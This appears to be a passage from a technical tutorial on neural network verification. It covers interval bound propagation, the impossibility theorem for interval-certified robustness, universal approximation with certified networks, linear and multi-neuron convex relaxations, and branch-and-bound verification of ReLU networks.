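The first layer rotates the square into a diamond whose corners lie 1.41 from the centre, so the bound of 1.41 on each coordinate is exact. But the smallest box around the diamond has twice its area. Interval analysis passes this whole box to the second layer, including the four corners that no input can reach, and encloses the rotated result in a box with twice the area again. After 20 layers, the reachable outputs fill less than a millionth of the computed box.

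The formulas show that this is the old problem with x − x. After two layers, the first coordinate is

(u + v)/√2 = x₁/2 − x₂/2 + x₁/2 + x₂/2

The two halves of x₂ should cancel. Interval analysis uses only the ranges of u and v, so it counts both halves as possible contributions and gives a maximum of 2 instead of 1. Multiplying the two weight matrices before computing bounds would remove the error, because their product is the identity matrix. This is possible here only because the ReLUs leave their inputs unchanged.

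People who compute the paths of moving systems met this growth long before neural network verification existed. They call it the *wrapping effect* because each step wraps a tilted set in an upright box. *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect* (Revol, 2022) gives the example of a digital filter that computes each new value as 1.8 times the previous value, minus 0.9 times the one before that, plus a small contribution from the incoming signal. The actual values settle near 14, but the interval for them is about 117 wide after 10 steps, 320,000 after 20, and 10³³ after 100. The subtraction keeps the filter stable, but subtracting an interval adds its width, so each width is 1.8 times the previous width plus 0.9 times the one before.

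The same rule applies to any repeated affine step with weight matrix A. Each step multiplies the true values by A and adds the bias, but it multiplies the interval widths by |A|, the matrix of absolute values of A's entries. If repeated multiplication by A shrinks every vector but repeated multiplication by |A| makes some grow, the intervals can diverge even though the system converges.

Krukowski and colleagues calculate how fast the boxes grow for layers that apply a random rotation or reflection to n values. Such a layer preserves all lengths, and each row of its weight matrix is a random vector of length 1. The absolute values of a row's entries add up to about √(2n/π) on average, and this sum is the factor by which one layer widens the box. For n = 100 it is about 8, so five layers widen the box by a factor of about 32,000. The smallest correct box for all five layers together is only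 about 8 times as wide as the original, because the five layers amount to a single rotation or reflection.

They take this as an explanation of why intervals work badly on networks trained in the ordinary way. The explanation is plausible, but the theorem covers only linear layers that preserve lengths. A trained network's weights can shrink or stretch the values, and its ReLUs cut off the negative part of every interval, which slows the intervals' growth. The 45-degree network needs its large biases to prevent this cutoff. The angle also matters, because a rotation by 90 degrees maps an upright box to another upright box, so the bounds stay exact.

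### Recovering the contradiction by working backwards

The information that interval analysis loses on the way forward is sometimes recoverable with nothing more than intervals. The trick is to carry the proof by contradiction backwards from the output, layer by layer. For y = 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) and the requirement y > 0, the reasoning goes as follows:

1. A counterexample has y ≤ 0, so ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) is at least 1.5.
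2. ReLU(−x) is at most 1, so ReLU(x) is at least 0.5. In the same way, ReLU(x) is at most 1, so ReLU(−x) is at least 0.5.
3. ReLU(x) is at least 0.5 only if x ≥ 0.5, and ReLU(−x) is at least 0.5 only if x ≤ −0.5.
4. No number is both at least 0.5 and at most −0.5, so there is no counterexample.

This proves the requirement that the forward pass left unknown. The last step is decisive because it restores the fact that the two copies of x are equal. The forward pass gave the copies separate intervals with no link between them. When the backward pass returns to x, the verifier can intersect these intervals, since x must lie in both.

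The backward rule for an affine unit generalises step 2. If a weighted sum has to reach some total, each term must be at least that total minus the largest possible sum of the other terms. For ReLU, if the output is at least some positive p, the input is too. If the output may be 0, the rule gives no lower limit on the input. None of these steps removes a point that could be a counterexample, so an empty box is a valid proof. The general technique is called interval constraint propagation.

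On this network, the method does as well as any method could, because it proves the requirement y > t for every t for which it is true. Step 2 shows that each hidden unit is at least 0.5 − t, which leads to the same contradiction whenever t is below 0.5. The true minimum of y is 0.5, so the requirement holds for exactly these values of t. For the false requirement y > 1, the hidden units only need to add up to 0.5. Either one can reach 0.5 alone, so the method can't shrink the region, which still contains the counterexamples.

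Narrowing can be slow, however. In the first two layers of the 45-degree network, without the biases, the first output equals x₁ and so never exceeds 1, but its forward bound is 2. To prove that this output stays below 1.01, the verifier assumes that it is at least 1.01 and looks for a contradiction. One backward pass narrows x₂ from [−1, 1] to [−0.98, 0.98]. Recomputing the forward bounds and repeating the backward pass gives [−0.96, 0.96]. The verifier needs about 50 such rounds to reach a contradiction, and more if the requirement has a smaller margin.

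It can also stall completely. Suppose x₁ and x₂ both lie in [−1, 1] and a counterexample would have to satisfy

x₁ = x₂ and x₁ = −x₂

The equations x₁ = x₂ and x₁ = −x₂ are both true only when x₁ = x₂ = 0. But neither equation alone narrows the box, because for every x₁ in [−1, 1], the x₂ that satisfies the equation is also in [−1, 1]. If x₁ = 0.7, for example, the first equation requires x₂ = 0.7 and the second requires x₂ = −0.7. Both values are in the box, which does not record that the equations require different values of x₂.

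If we also require x₁ to be at least 0.5 away from zero, the three conditions contradict one another, so no counterexample exists. But the new condition rules out only values in the middle of [−1, 1], and the smallest interval that contains the rest is still [−1, 1], so the box stays the same however many times the verifier repeats the procedure. To find the contradiction, the verifier would have to consider the two equations together, for instance with a relaxation that keeps relations between units, or split the region into cases with x₁ positive and x₁ negative.

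## Are there true properties that interval analysis cannot prove for any network?

Each failure so far has been specific to one network. Interval analysis can't prove y > 0 for y = 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), but a network with a single unit that computes |x| represents the same function and has exact bounds. Mirman and colleagues proved that, for ReLU networks, a failed proof can't always be fixed by finding another network that does the same task with tighter bounds. They describe a task with only three points that some ReLU networks solve perfectly, and show that interval analysis fails to prove part of the solution on every such network.

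### Three points on a line

The points are −2, 0 and 2, and their labels are −1, +1 and −1. A network with one input and one output classifies a point correctly if its output has the same sign as the label. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so the intervals of radius r around them are separate when r is below 1. The task is to get the sign right everywhere on all three intervals, for every r below 1.

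Lowering the earlier network by 0.5 gives a solution:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

This is 1 − |x|, which is positive between −1 and 1 and negative outside. Interval analysis can prove only part of this:

| Inputs | True range of f | Interval bounds | Proof exists for |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−2 − r, −2 + r] | [−1 − r, −1 + r] | [−1 − r, −1 + r] | every r below 1 |
| [−r, r] | [1 − r, 1] | [1 − 2r, 1] | r below 0.5 |
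| [2 − r, 2 + r] | [−1 − r, −1 + r] | [−1 − r, −1 + r] | every r below 1 |

The bounds are loose only around 0, where both hidden units can be active.

Robust classifiers are easy to find for such tasks. For any finite set of labelled points on a line, Mirman and colleagues build a network with one hidden layer whose output has the correct sign around each point, out to half the smallest distance between points. Three ReLUs per point form a triangular bump. For the three points here, this network also equals 1 − |x| between −2 and 2.

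Their impossibility theorem states that no feed-forward ReLU network, whatever its depth, width or shape, allows interval analysis to prove the correct sign on all three intervals for every r below 1. In the journal version of the paper, *The Fundamental Limits of Neural Networks for Interval Certified Robustness*, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2022) call it a paradox that every dataset has a robust classifier but some very simple datasets have no provably robust one.

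The radius at which the proof fails can differ between networks. For 1 − |x|, written as above, it is 0.5. The theorem guarantees only that every network has such a radius below 1.

### Why every network fails

Suppose a network f solves the task. Its output is positive just to the right of −1 and negative just to the left. ReLU networks are continuous, so f(−1) = 0, and for the same reason f(1) = 0. Between these two inputs, the output is always positive. The rest of the proof shows that the interval bounds include 0 before r reaches 1.

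Mirman and colleagues prove this by induction over the network's elementary operations, for any number of inputs. With one input, a shorter induction is enough. For each unit u, take the midpoint between its values at x = −1 and x = 1. The induction shows that, for some r below 1, the interval the analysis computes for u on [−r, r] contains this midpoint.

- **Input.** The values are −1 and 1, and the midpoint 0 lies in every interval [−r, r].
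- **Affine unit.** The unit adds up earlier units with fixed weights and a bias, so its midpoint is the same weighted sum of their midpoints. Choose r large enough that each earlier interval contains its midpoint. The vector of midpoints then lies in the incoming box, and since the affine rule is sound, the new interval contains the result.
- **ReLU unit with different values at −1 and 1.** The midpoint lies strictly between the two values. As r approaches 1, the unit's values at −r and r approach its values at −1 and 1. For r close enough to 1, they lie on either side of the midpoint, so any interval that contains both contains the midpoint too.
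- **ReLU unit with the same value v at −1 and 1.** ReLU never decreases, so if it returns v for two numbers, it also returns v for every number between them, including their midpoint. The incoming interval contains that midpoint for some r below 1, so the outgoing interval contains v.

Widening the input interval never removes values from a later interval, so a single r below 1 works for all the units. The two output values are both 0, so their midpoint is also 0. The interval bounds on [−r, r] therefore include 0, and the verifier can't prove that the output is positive there.

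In the example, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) are each 0 at one end and 1 at the other, so both midpoints are 0.5. The box for the hidden units contains the point (0.5, 0.5) once r reaches 0.5, and the output for that point is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.

The ReLU steps use only the fact that ReLU is continuous and never decreases. This is consistent with Mirman and colleagues' remark that their theorems extend to other monotone activation functions, provided they are bounded. The argument does not cover a unit that computes |x|, because it returns 1 at both −1 and 1 but 0 at their midpoint. But in the group's preliminary experiments, networks with such units were no easier to train or verify.

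### Pushing the failure close to the boundary

A network can come very close to solving the task provably. The necessary ingredient is a step function whose interval bounds are exact, which Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, build from two ReLUs, one inside the other:

step(x) = β − ReLU(β − β/(x₁ − x₀) · ReLU(x − x₀))

The step is 0 up to x₀, rises in a straight line to β at x₁, and stays there. The inner ReLU sets negative values to 0, and the outer one caps values at β.

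The nesting matters because it uses x only once, which avoids the dependency problem. For example, a step from 0 to 1 with x₀ = 0 and x₁ = 1 has the nested form 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)). If x ranges over [0, 3], the inner ReLU has the interval [0, 3], subtracting it from 1 gives [−2, 1], the outer ReLU cuts this to [0, 1], and subtracting that from 1 gives [0, 1], which is exact. The same function can be written with the ReLUs side by side, as ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), but interval analysis then computes [0, 3] minus [0, 2], which is [−2, 3].

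Now build a classifier for the three points from two steps of height 2. One rises between −1 − s and −1 + s, the other between 1 − s and 1 + s, for some s between 0 and 1:

g(x) = −1 + (step around −1) − (step around 1)

The output is −1 on the far left, climbs to +1 around the point −1, and drops back to −1 around the point 1. It crosses zero at exactly −1 and 1, so g has the correct sign on all three intervals for every r below 1. Interval analysis proves this for every r below 1 around the outer points. Around 0, it succeeds for every r below 1 − s/2:

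| s | Slope of g where it crosses zero | Middle interval provable for r below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.95 |
| 0.02 | 50 | 0.99 |

For s = 1, g is 1 − |x| between −2 and 2, and the limit is the same as before. As s shrinks, both steps stay flat over more of the middle interval, and interval analysis loses precision only when [−r, r] overlaps both slopes. With s = 0.02 and r = 0.99, the rising step is at least 1.5 (at the left end) and the step around 1 is at most 0.5 (at the right end). The lower bound on g is then −1 + 1.5 − 0.5 = 0, although the true minimum is 0.5.

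The impossibility theorem therefore allows proofs at 99% or 99.9% of the radius with only four ReLUs, but it rules out a single network that succeeds at every radius below 1. As the radius approaches 1, the network's output must change more and more abruptly between the classes.

### Exact bounds for functions that never turn back

Step functions also give exact bounds on *every* interval for any function that consists of straight pieces and never decreases. Such a function is a starting value plus one step for each piece that rises. For example, suppose a function rises from 0 to 2 as x goes from 0 to 1, and from 2 to 2.5 as x goes from 1 to 2. It is the sum of a step of height 2 and a step of height 0.5. On [0.5, 1.5], the first step lies in [1, 2] and the second in [0, 0.25], so the bounds on their sum are [1, 2.25], which is the true range.

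Both steps use x, so the network copies it. As in x + x, the copies don't loosen the bounds, because all the steps rise together. Baader, Müller and colleagues use this construction to prove that every monotone piecewise-linear function of one input has a ReLU network with exact interval bounds. For a decreasing function, the network subtracts the steps instead of adding them.

Among continuous functions of one input, interval analysis can give exact bounds on every interval only for monotone ones. If a continuous function rises and later falls, it takes some value v at two inputs a and b and stays above v in between. The midpoint argument used for −1 and 1 also applies to a and b, so some interval strictly between them has bounds that include v, even though the function never takes that value there. The same holds for a function that falls and later rises.

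The journal abstract by Mirman and colleagues states the result more broadly: interval analysis can't be precise everywhere for a non-invertible function. Taken literally, that is wrong. ReLU isn't invertible, since it sends every negative number to 0, but its interval rule is exact. Flat stretches cause no imprecision, because every input between two points on a flat stretch produces the same value. The imprecision arises when a function takes a value, moves away from it, and later returns to it.

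With two inputs, interval analysis can fail even for monotone functions. The function max(x, y) equals 1 at both (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the smallest box around these two points is the unit square. By the general form of the theorem, any ReLU network for max(x, y) has some box strictly inside the square on which its interval bounds include 1. But both coordinates are below 1 on that box, so the true maximum is too. The analysis fails here even though the true maximum over a box is easy to compute, since it is the function's value at the upper corner. Tighter relaxations also have limits. Baader and colleagues proved in the 2023 paper that even the best relaxation that treats ReLUs one at a time is not exact for any network that computes max(x, y), and *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) shows that relaxations that treat several together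 can have arbitrarily large errors.

### One hidden layer runs out much sooner

The nested step needs two hidden layers. With only one hidden layer, the limits are far more severe and apply at radii well below the theoretical maximum.

Mirman and colleagues place points at 2, 4, 6 and so on, with labels that alternate between −1 and +1. The network must output exactly −1 or +1 at each point, and interval analysis must prove the correct sign within a radius α of it. They show that no ReLU network with a single hidden layer, however many units it has, can do this for ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more points, where the brackets mean rounding up. This threshold is 9 points for α = 0.5 and 25 for α = 0.1.

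This is because a ReLU that switches on at some point stays on from there. If the graph has to turn back later, the network can only do this by adding another unit whose contribution has the opposite sign. The two contributions cancel in the network's actual output, but interval analysis adds the widths of their bounds.

Mirman and colleagues prove the limit by induction. For 25 points and a radius of 0.1, a direct count gives the same result:

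1. The output changes by 2 between neighbouring points, which are 2 apart. Each of the 24 gaps therefore contains a place where the slope is at least 1 or at most −1, in alternation, starting with an upward gap.
2. The slope has to swing from at most −1 back to at least 1 on 11 occasions. Each swing raises the slope by at least 2, which makes at least 22 in total.
3. Only units with a positive output weight can bend the graph upwards, so the slopes of these units must have sizes that add up to at least 22.
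4. Each of these units stays active either all the way to the last point or all the way back to the first. At one of the two ends, the active ones have slopes adding up to at least 11, and they all grow in the outward direction.
5. Moving outwards by 0.1 raises their contribution by at least 1.1. Units with negative weights may cancel this rise in the true output, but the upper bound takes each term at its own maximum. It is therefore at least −1 + 1.1 = 0.1.

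Both end points have the label −1, so the upper bound had to stay below 0.

A second hidden layer removes this limit. If the network consists of nested steps, one between each pair of neighbouring points, every step is exactly constant outside its own narrow slope, so only the two nearest steps can vary around any given point. Interval analysis can then prove a radius of 0.99 for any number of alternating points, just as it did for three.

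### Any function, up to a small error

The impossibility theorem had a predecessor that seems to contradict it, by the same three people. Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, proved an interval version of the universal approximation theorem. The classical theorem states that for any continuous function on a bounded, closed region and any error δ > 0, some neural network stays within δ of the function everywhere. The interval version adds a guarantee about the bounds. Let l and u be the true minimum and maximum of the target function on a box B. Then some ReLU network has interval bounds on B that satisfy

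[l + δ, u − δ] ⊆ interval bounds on B ⊆ [l − δ, u + δ]

and the same network achieves this for *every* box B in the region. The bounds extend at most δ beyond the true range of the target, and they miss at most δ of it at either end. They can miss a little because they are sound for the network, which only approximates the target.

The proof cuts the target function into horizontal slices of height δ/2. For each slice, it builds a small network whose output lies between 0 and 1. The output is 1 where the target is clearly above the slice and 0 where it is clearly below. The full network adds up these outputs and multiplies the sum by δ/2. On a given box, interval analysis computes an output of exactly 1 for slices well below the target's range, exactly 0 for slices well above it, and [0, 1] for slices in the middle. This last interval is correct because the target passes through those slices.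 Only two slices near the minimum and two near the maximum can introduce an error, so each bound is off by at most δ.

In an example from the paper, the target is −x³ + 3x between −2 and 2, with five slices and δ = 1.6. On [−1, 1], the true range is [−2, 2] and the interval bounds are [−2, 1.2]. The upper bound is 0.8 too low, which is within the permitted error δ.

Each slice network consists of bumps, which are 1 on some box and fall quickly to 0 around it. A fine grid with one bump per cell is enough for classical approximation, but not for interval analysis. If an input box spans two cells, each of the two bumps is 0 somewhere in it, so the lower bound on their sum is 0, even if their true sum is always 1. Baader and colleagues avoid this instance of the dependency problem by also including bumps for larger boxes made of many cells. If one bump covers the entire input box, its lower and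 upper bounds are both 1. The other bumps can only add to the sum, which the network then clips at 1.

Wang and colleagues later extended the theorem from ReLU to nearly all common activation functions, including the sigmoid and tanh. Their construction needs a function that never decreases and levels off on both sides, which the network makes steep enough to act as a step. ReLU doesn't level off on the right, but nesting it as before gives ReLU(1 − ReLU(−x)), which levels off on both sides.

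### How both theorems can be true

The difference lies in the margin, which is how far the output stays from zero, where the label changes. For the target function 1 − |x|, the true minimum on [−r, r] is 1 − r. With δ = 0.01, the interval version of the approximation theorem therefore provides a network whose lower bound is at least 0.99 − r, which proves a positive output for every r below 0.99. Extending this to every r below 0.999 requires a smaller δ and another network. But the three-point task requires a single network to work for every r below 1, and as r approaches 1, the margin falls below any δ fixed in advance.

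Wang and colleagues explicitly assume that an ideal classifier is robust within ε of each point in some set, and that its output never lies exactly on the class boundary within these regions. The output's smallest distance from the boundary is then positive, at least if the set is finite. Any δ below that distance gives a network that agrees with the classifier on the points and is provably robust around them.

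This condition is easy to meet in practice. A robustness benchmark has finitely many images and a fixed ε. If the regions around images with different labels don't touch, a continuous function can separate them with a positive margin. There is then a single network for which interval analysis can prove robustness on every region.

The impossibility theorem doesn't adequately explain the gap between the accuracy of ordinary networks and the accuracy that researchers can prove, although Mirman and colleagues present it as an explanation. It excludes proofs only in the limit where neighbouring regions touch, and the four-ReLU network shows how thin the excluded part can be. The limit on one-layer networks is more serious, but it doesn't apply to the deeper networks that people verify in practice. Baader and colleagues' 2019 explanation is more plausible. They concluded from their own theorem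 that if training fails to find a network that is both accurate and provable, either the network was too small or the training procedure didn't find the right weights.

Finite precision weakens the impossibility result further. In 32-bit arithmetic, the largest number below 1 is 1 − 2⁻²⁴, so an interval around 0 with a representable radius below 1 always leaves a gap of at least 2⁻²⁴ before the boundary. If s = 2⁻²⁴, interval analysis can verify g on all of these intervals, at least when the verifier and the network calculate with exact real numbers, but g then has a slope of about 17 million. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (2025) extends the positive result to networks that run in floating-point arithmetic. Its proof relies on rounding, which makes some sums in the construction map a whole interval of inputs to a single number.

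### The networks exist, but finding them is hard

The known constructions are far too large to build. If each input axis has two grid steps, it contains three intervals (the two halves and the whole), so a picture with 784 pixels has 3⁷⁸⁴ grid boxes. A slice may need bumps for a large share of them. Wang and colleagues reduced the number of ReLUs needed for one bump with m inputs from 10m − 3 to 4m + 2 (from 7,837 to 3,138 for 784 pixels), but this makes no practical difference when the number of bumps has hundreds of digits.

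A cleverer construction might be smaller, but Wang and colleagues show that an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. They consider the task of estimating a network's minimum and maximum output to within δ, when its inputs and output lie between 0 and 1. If δ is at least 0.5, the task is trivial, because 0.5 is always a good enough answer for both. For any smaller δ, even 0.49, the task is at least as hard as every problem in NP, a class that includes many famous problems with no known fast algorithm.

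The proof turns a logical formula into a network with one input per variable. The network's maximum output is above 0.5 + δ if some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula, and at most 0.5 − δ otherwise. Estimating the maximum to within δ is therefore enough to decide whether the formula can be satisfied, which is the standard example of a hard problem in NP.

If a fast procedure could convert any network into one that computes nearly the same function and has tight interval bounds, we could convert the network for the formula, run interval analysis once on the whole input region, and read the answer from the bounds. No such procedure exists unless every problem in NP has a fast algorithm, which few computer scientists believe. A developer with a robust network therefore has no efficient general method for turning it into one that interval analysis can prove robust.

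This is a worst-case result. The hard networks encode logical puzzles, and a network that recognises digits may be much easier to convert. Training is also less constrained than conversion because it doesn't have to reproduce a given function on every box. Any function that classifies the data well and has tight bounds will do.

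## Do tighter relaxations and case splitting close the gap?

Interval analysis can't prove that y > 0 for the network y = 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), because it allows both hidden units to be at their maxima at the same time, which doesn't happen for any x. A verifier can prove it with a tighter relaxation that tracks how each unit depends on x, or by splitting the range of x into cases and bounding each one separately. On harder networks, tighter relaxations still fail to prove some true properties. Case splitting eventually proves all of them, but the number of cases can grow exponentially.

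### Bounds that depend on the input

Interval analysis bounds each unit by two numbers. DeepPoly (2019) and CROWN (2018) bound it by two linear functions of the network's input. Baader and colleagues describe the two methods as mathematically identical in their 2023 paper. For a unit with value v and an input vector x, the bounds have the form

a·x + b ≤ v ≤ c·x + d

Affine units need no approximation, because a weighted sum of linear functions is linear. A ReLU whose input v lies in [l, u] needs none either if l and u have the same sign, since it then either passes v through or returns 0. Such a unit is *stable*. If l is negative and u is positive, the unit is *unstable*, and the method encloses the graph of the ReLU between two straight lines:

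λ·v ≤ ReLU(v) ≤ u(v − l)/(u − l)

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). The lower line can have any slope λ from 0 to 1, although most implementations use either 0 or 1.

In the example, the inputs to both ReLUs lie in [−1, 1], so the upper lines are

ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2
ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2

The right-hand sides add up to 1 for every x, so y ≥ 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, which is the true minimum. The verifier adds the two lines before replacing x with its range, so x cancels. Interval analysis replaces x with its range first, which prevents the cancellation.

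In a deeper network, the verifier works backwards from the output. To find a lower bound, it writes the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer. It then replaces each unit with a positive weight by its lower line, and each unit with a negative weight by its upper line. This gives an expression in the previous layer's values, and the verifier repeats the step until only the input remains. Every ReLU in the 20-layer network of 45-degree rotations is stable, so this procedure gives the exact maximum of 1, while the interval bound reaches 1,024.

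The extra precision requires more computation. The lines for each ReLU depend on its l and u, so the verifier has to repeat the backward substitution for every layer. The number of substitution steps grows with the square of the depth, whereas interval analysis makes a single pass.

The choice of λ can greatly affect the bound. The network y = 1.5 + x − 2·ReLU(x) computes the same function as the example. The upper line again gives the exact minimum of 0.5. For the maximum, λ = 0 gives y ≤ 1.5 + x and λ = 1 gives y ≤ 1.5 − x, both of which can reach 2.5. Only λ = 0.5 makes x cancel and gives the true maximum of 1.5. Some verifiers therefore adjust the slopes for each problem.

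### The triangle relaxation

A verifier can also keep both lower lines at once. If h is the output of an unstable ReLU with input v, the *triangle relaxation* requires

h ≥ 0, h ≥ v, and h ≤ u(v − l)/(u − l)

These inequalities enclose a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). This triangle is the *convex hull* of the ReLU's graph, the smallest convex set that contains the graph. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. For l = −1 and u = 1, the triangle has an area of 0.5, compared with 1 for the region between DeepPoly's lines when λ is 0 or 1, and 2 for the interval box.

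For the network y = 1.5 + x − 2·ReLU(x), the triangle gives the exact maximum without having to choose a slope. ReLU(x) is at least the larger of 0 and x, so y is at most 1.5 − |x|. In larger networks, combining these inequalities requires linear programming, which finds the largest or smallest value of a linear expression subject to linear inequalities. Solving each linear program takes polynomial time, but a verifier may have to solve one for every bound in the network.

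As the previous section explained, interval analysis can be exact on every interval only for functions of one input that never switch between rising and falling. Baader and colleagues prove that DeepPoly and the triangle relaxation can also be exact for every convex piecewise-linear function of one input, if a suitable network computes it. Convex means that the slope never decreases, as with |x|. The same result holds for piecewise-linear functions whose slope never increases, such as 1.5 − |x|.

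The proof for the triangle starts by writing a convex piecewise-linear function as a linear function plus ReLUs with positive weights, one for each kink. The triangle's upper line for each ReLU joins the ends of that ReLU's graph. Together with the linear function, these lines add up to the line joining the ends of the whole function's graph. A convex function reaches its maximum at one of those ends, so the upper bound is exact. From below, the triangle follows each ReLU exactly, so the sum follows the whole function and the lower bound is exact too.

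This works whether each ReLU opens to the left or to the right, so a function with 20 kinks has 2²⁰ (about a million) such networks with exact triangle bounds. DeepPoly with λ fixed at 0 is exact for only one of them. Baader and colleagues suggest that having more networks to choose from could make it easier to train accurate ones with tight bounds, if training with the triangle can be made to work.

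### The maximum of two numbers

With two inputs, the triangle fails on one of the simplest functions there is. We can compute the larger of two numbers with a single ReLU:

max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y)

Suppose x and y each lie in [0, 1], so that the true maximum of the output is 1. Interval analysis puts x − y in [−1, 1] and the ReLU in [0, 1], and adding y gives an upper bound of 2. The triangle gives

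y + ReLU(x − y) ≤ y + (x − y + 1)/2 = (x + y + 1)/2

which is at most 1.5. It reaches 1.5 at x = y = 1, where the ReLU is actually 0 but the upper line allows 0.5.

No other ReLU network for the maximum avoids the problem. Baader and colleagues prove this as follows:

1. A finite network divides the plane into finitely many pieces and is affine on each. Some point on the diagonal x = y therefore has a small square around it in which every ReLU is always on, always off, or switches exactly on the diagonal.
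2. Within this square, they replace the network layer by layer with one that has a single ReLU, applied to x − y. The replacement never loosens the triangle bounds.
3. The only network of this form that computes the maximum is y + ReLU(x − y).
4. On a square with side s, the triangle bound for that network is too high by s/2. The bound for the original network must be at least as high.

By the theorem, every network fails on *some* box, but that box need not be the unit square. The network 1 − ReLU(1 − y − ReLU(x − y)) also computes the maximum for inputs in [0, 1], but it cuts the result off at 1. On the unit square, even its interval bounds are exact. But on the smaller square [0, 0.5]², the cut-off has no effect, and the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 0.75 instead of 0.5.

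The triangle is the smallest convex set around the graph of one ReLU, so no method that encloses each ReLU in its own convex set can be more precise, a limit known as the single-neuron convex barrier. According to Baader and colleagues, Salman and co-authors showed in 2019 that this barrier applies to a family of methods that includes intervals, DeepPoly and the triangle. Salman's group also found that it matters in practice. On a wide range of networks, the triangle could prove robustness for substantially fewer images than withstood attacks.

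### Bounding several units together

The triangle bound for max(x, y) is loose because it leaves out the inequality ReLU(x − y) ≤ 1 − y, which holds because x and y are at most 1. Adding y to both sides gives the exact bound of 1. The triangle relaxation can't include this inequality because it relates the ReLU's output only to its input, x − y, and the inequality also involves y on its own.

*Multi-neuron relaxations* enclose the values of several units in a single convex set, so they can include such inequalities. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev) shows that one such relaxation gives exact bounds for the maximum of any number of inputs between 0 and 1. The network takes the maximum of the first two inputs, then the maximum of that result and the next input, and so on. An earlier multi-neuron method, k-ReLU, would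 still return an upper bound of 1.5 for two inputs, because it groups only unstable units and the two-input network has just one.

But even a multi-neuron relaxation that computes the exact convex hull for each layer can fail to prove true properties, as a small extension of the running example shows. The two hidden values trace an L, whose convex hull is the triangle with corners (0, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 0). This triangle excludes the corner (1, 1) that made interval analysis too loose, but it includes the point (0.5, 0.5), which no x produces.

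Now add a layer that computes

|h₁ − 0.5| + |h₂ − 0.5|

where h₁ and h₂ are the hidden values and each absolute value takes two ReLUs. On the L, this is never less than 0.5. At (0.5, 0.5) it is 0, so a relaxation that treats one layer at a time can't give a lower bound above 0. The constraints for the new layer don't help, because they describe what the layer does with a pair of hidden values, not whether the pair can occur. Multiplying the output by 1,000 multiplies the error by 1,000, so the error can be as large as we like.

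A relaxation that covers both layers at once would be exact here. Mao and colleagues defeat such relaxations by inserting layers that pass their values on unchanged between the two, until they are too far apart to be covered together. Their proof works for relaxations that cover any fixed share of a network's layers below 100%, even 99%. Covering all the layers at once gives exact bounds, but it amounts to solving the original problem.

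Mao and colleagues also prove that any network can be rewritten so that, on a given input region, the best layer-by-layer relaxation is exact. The rewritten network cuts off the output at its true minimum and maximum, so building it requires already knowing these bounds. They present this as something no single-neuron relaxation could achieve, but that comparison isn't fair. For one fixed region, the same rewriting makes even interval bounds exact, as it did for the maximum on the unit square. Baader and colleagues set a stricter requirement of exact bounds on every box. Multi-neuron relaxations do have this advantage for y + ReLU(x − y). The output is a linear function of y and the ReLU's value, so its maximum over the convex hull of the value pairs they can take is always the true maximum.

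### Splitting into cases

*Branch and bound* accepts that the bounds on a large region may be loose and divides the region until they are tight enough. The verifier starts with the whole input region and proceeds as follows:

1. Bound the output on the region. If the bounds prove the requirement there, the region is finished.
2. Otherwise, run an attack. If it finds a counterexample, stop and report that the requirement is false.
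3. Otherwise, split the region in two and repeat the procedure for each part.

If every region is finished, the parts together cover all the inputs, so the verifier has proved the requirement.

In the running example, one split at x = 0 is enough to prove y > 0, even with interval bounds. For x in [−1, 0], ReLU(x) is 0 and ReLU(−x) lies in [0, 1], so y lies in [0.5, 1.5]. For x in [0, 1], the ranges of the two units are swapped, so y has the same bounds.

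Splitting can also refute a requirement without an attack. Suppose the requirement is y > 1. Both halves still give bounds of [0.5, 1.5] on y, which neither prove nor refute it. After another split, the bounds for x in [0.5, 1] are [0.5, 1], so every input there is a counterexample.

The verifier can split an unstable ReLU into its two cases, as Reluplex does, instead of splitting the input box. The two methods make the same cut in the running example but differ for max(x, y). Suppose we want to prove that the maximum is below 1.01 on the unit square. Splitting the ReLU gives one case in which the output equals x and another in which it equals y. Neither can exceed 1, so two cases are enough. If we instead keep dividing the square into quarters and use the triangle bound, the bound on the box at the top right corner stays too loose until the box's side is 1/64. The proof then takes 19 boxes,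 and a smaller margin would take more.

Splitting ReLUs makes a verifier complete, at least in exact arithmetic. Once the verifier has fixed every ReLU as active or inactive, the network is affine on the remaining region, and linear programming finds the exact minimum of the output. The number of cases is finite, as with Reluplex, so the procedure always ends with a correct answer.

Interval bounds alone are not enough for this argument. In the 45-degree network, every ReLU is already stable, so there are no ReLU cases to split, yet the interval bounds are far too wide. Splitting the input box does tighten the bounds, because their error shrinks with the box, and it eventually proves any requirement that holds with some margin. Without a margin, splitting may never finish. For example, the interval lower bound for x − x is negative on any box of positive width, so no number of splits proves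 that x − x ≥ 0.

A split ReLU also gives the verifier a new fact to use. Suppose the case requires z ≥ 0, where z is the input to the ReLU, and we want a lower bound on the output f. For any β ≥ 0,

f ≥ f − β·z

so a lower bound on the right-hand side is also a lower bound on f. For example, f = x₁ − x₂ can be as low as −2 when both inputs lie in [−1, 1]. If the case requires x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, then β = 1 makes the right-hand side 0, and the bound rises from −2 to 0. β-CROWN, a widely used extension of CROWN, uses split constraints in this way and looks for good values of β, which is much faster than solving a linear program for each case.

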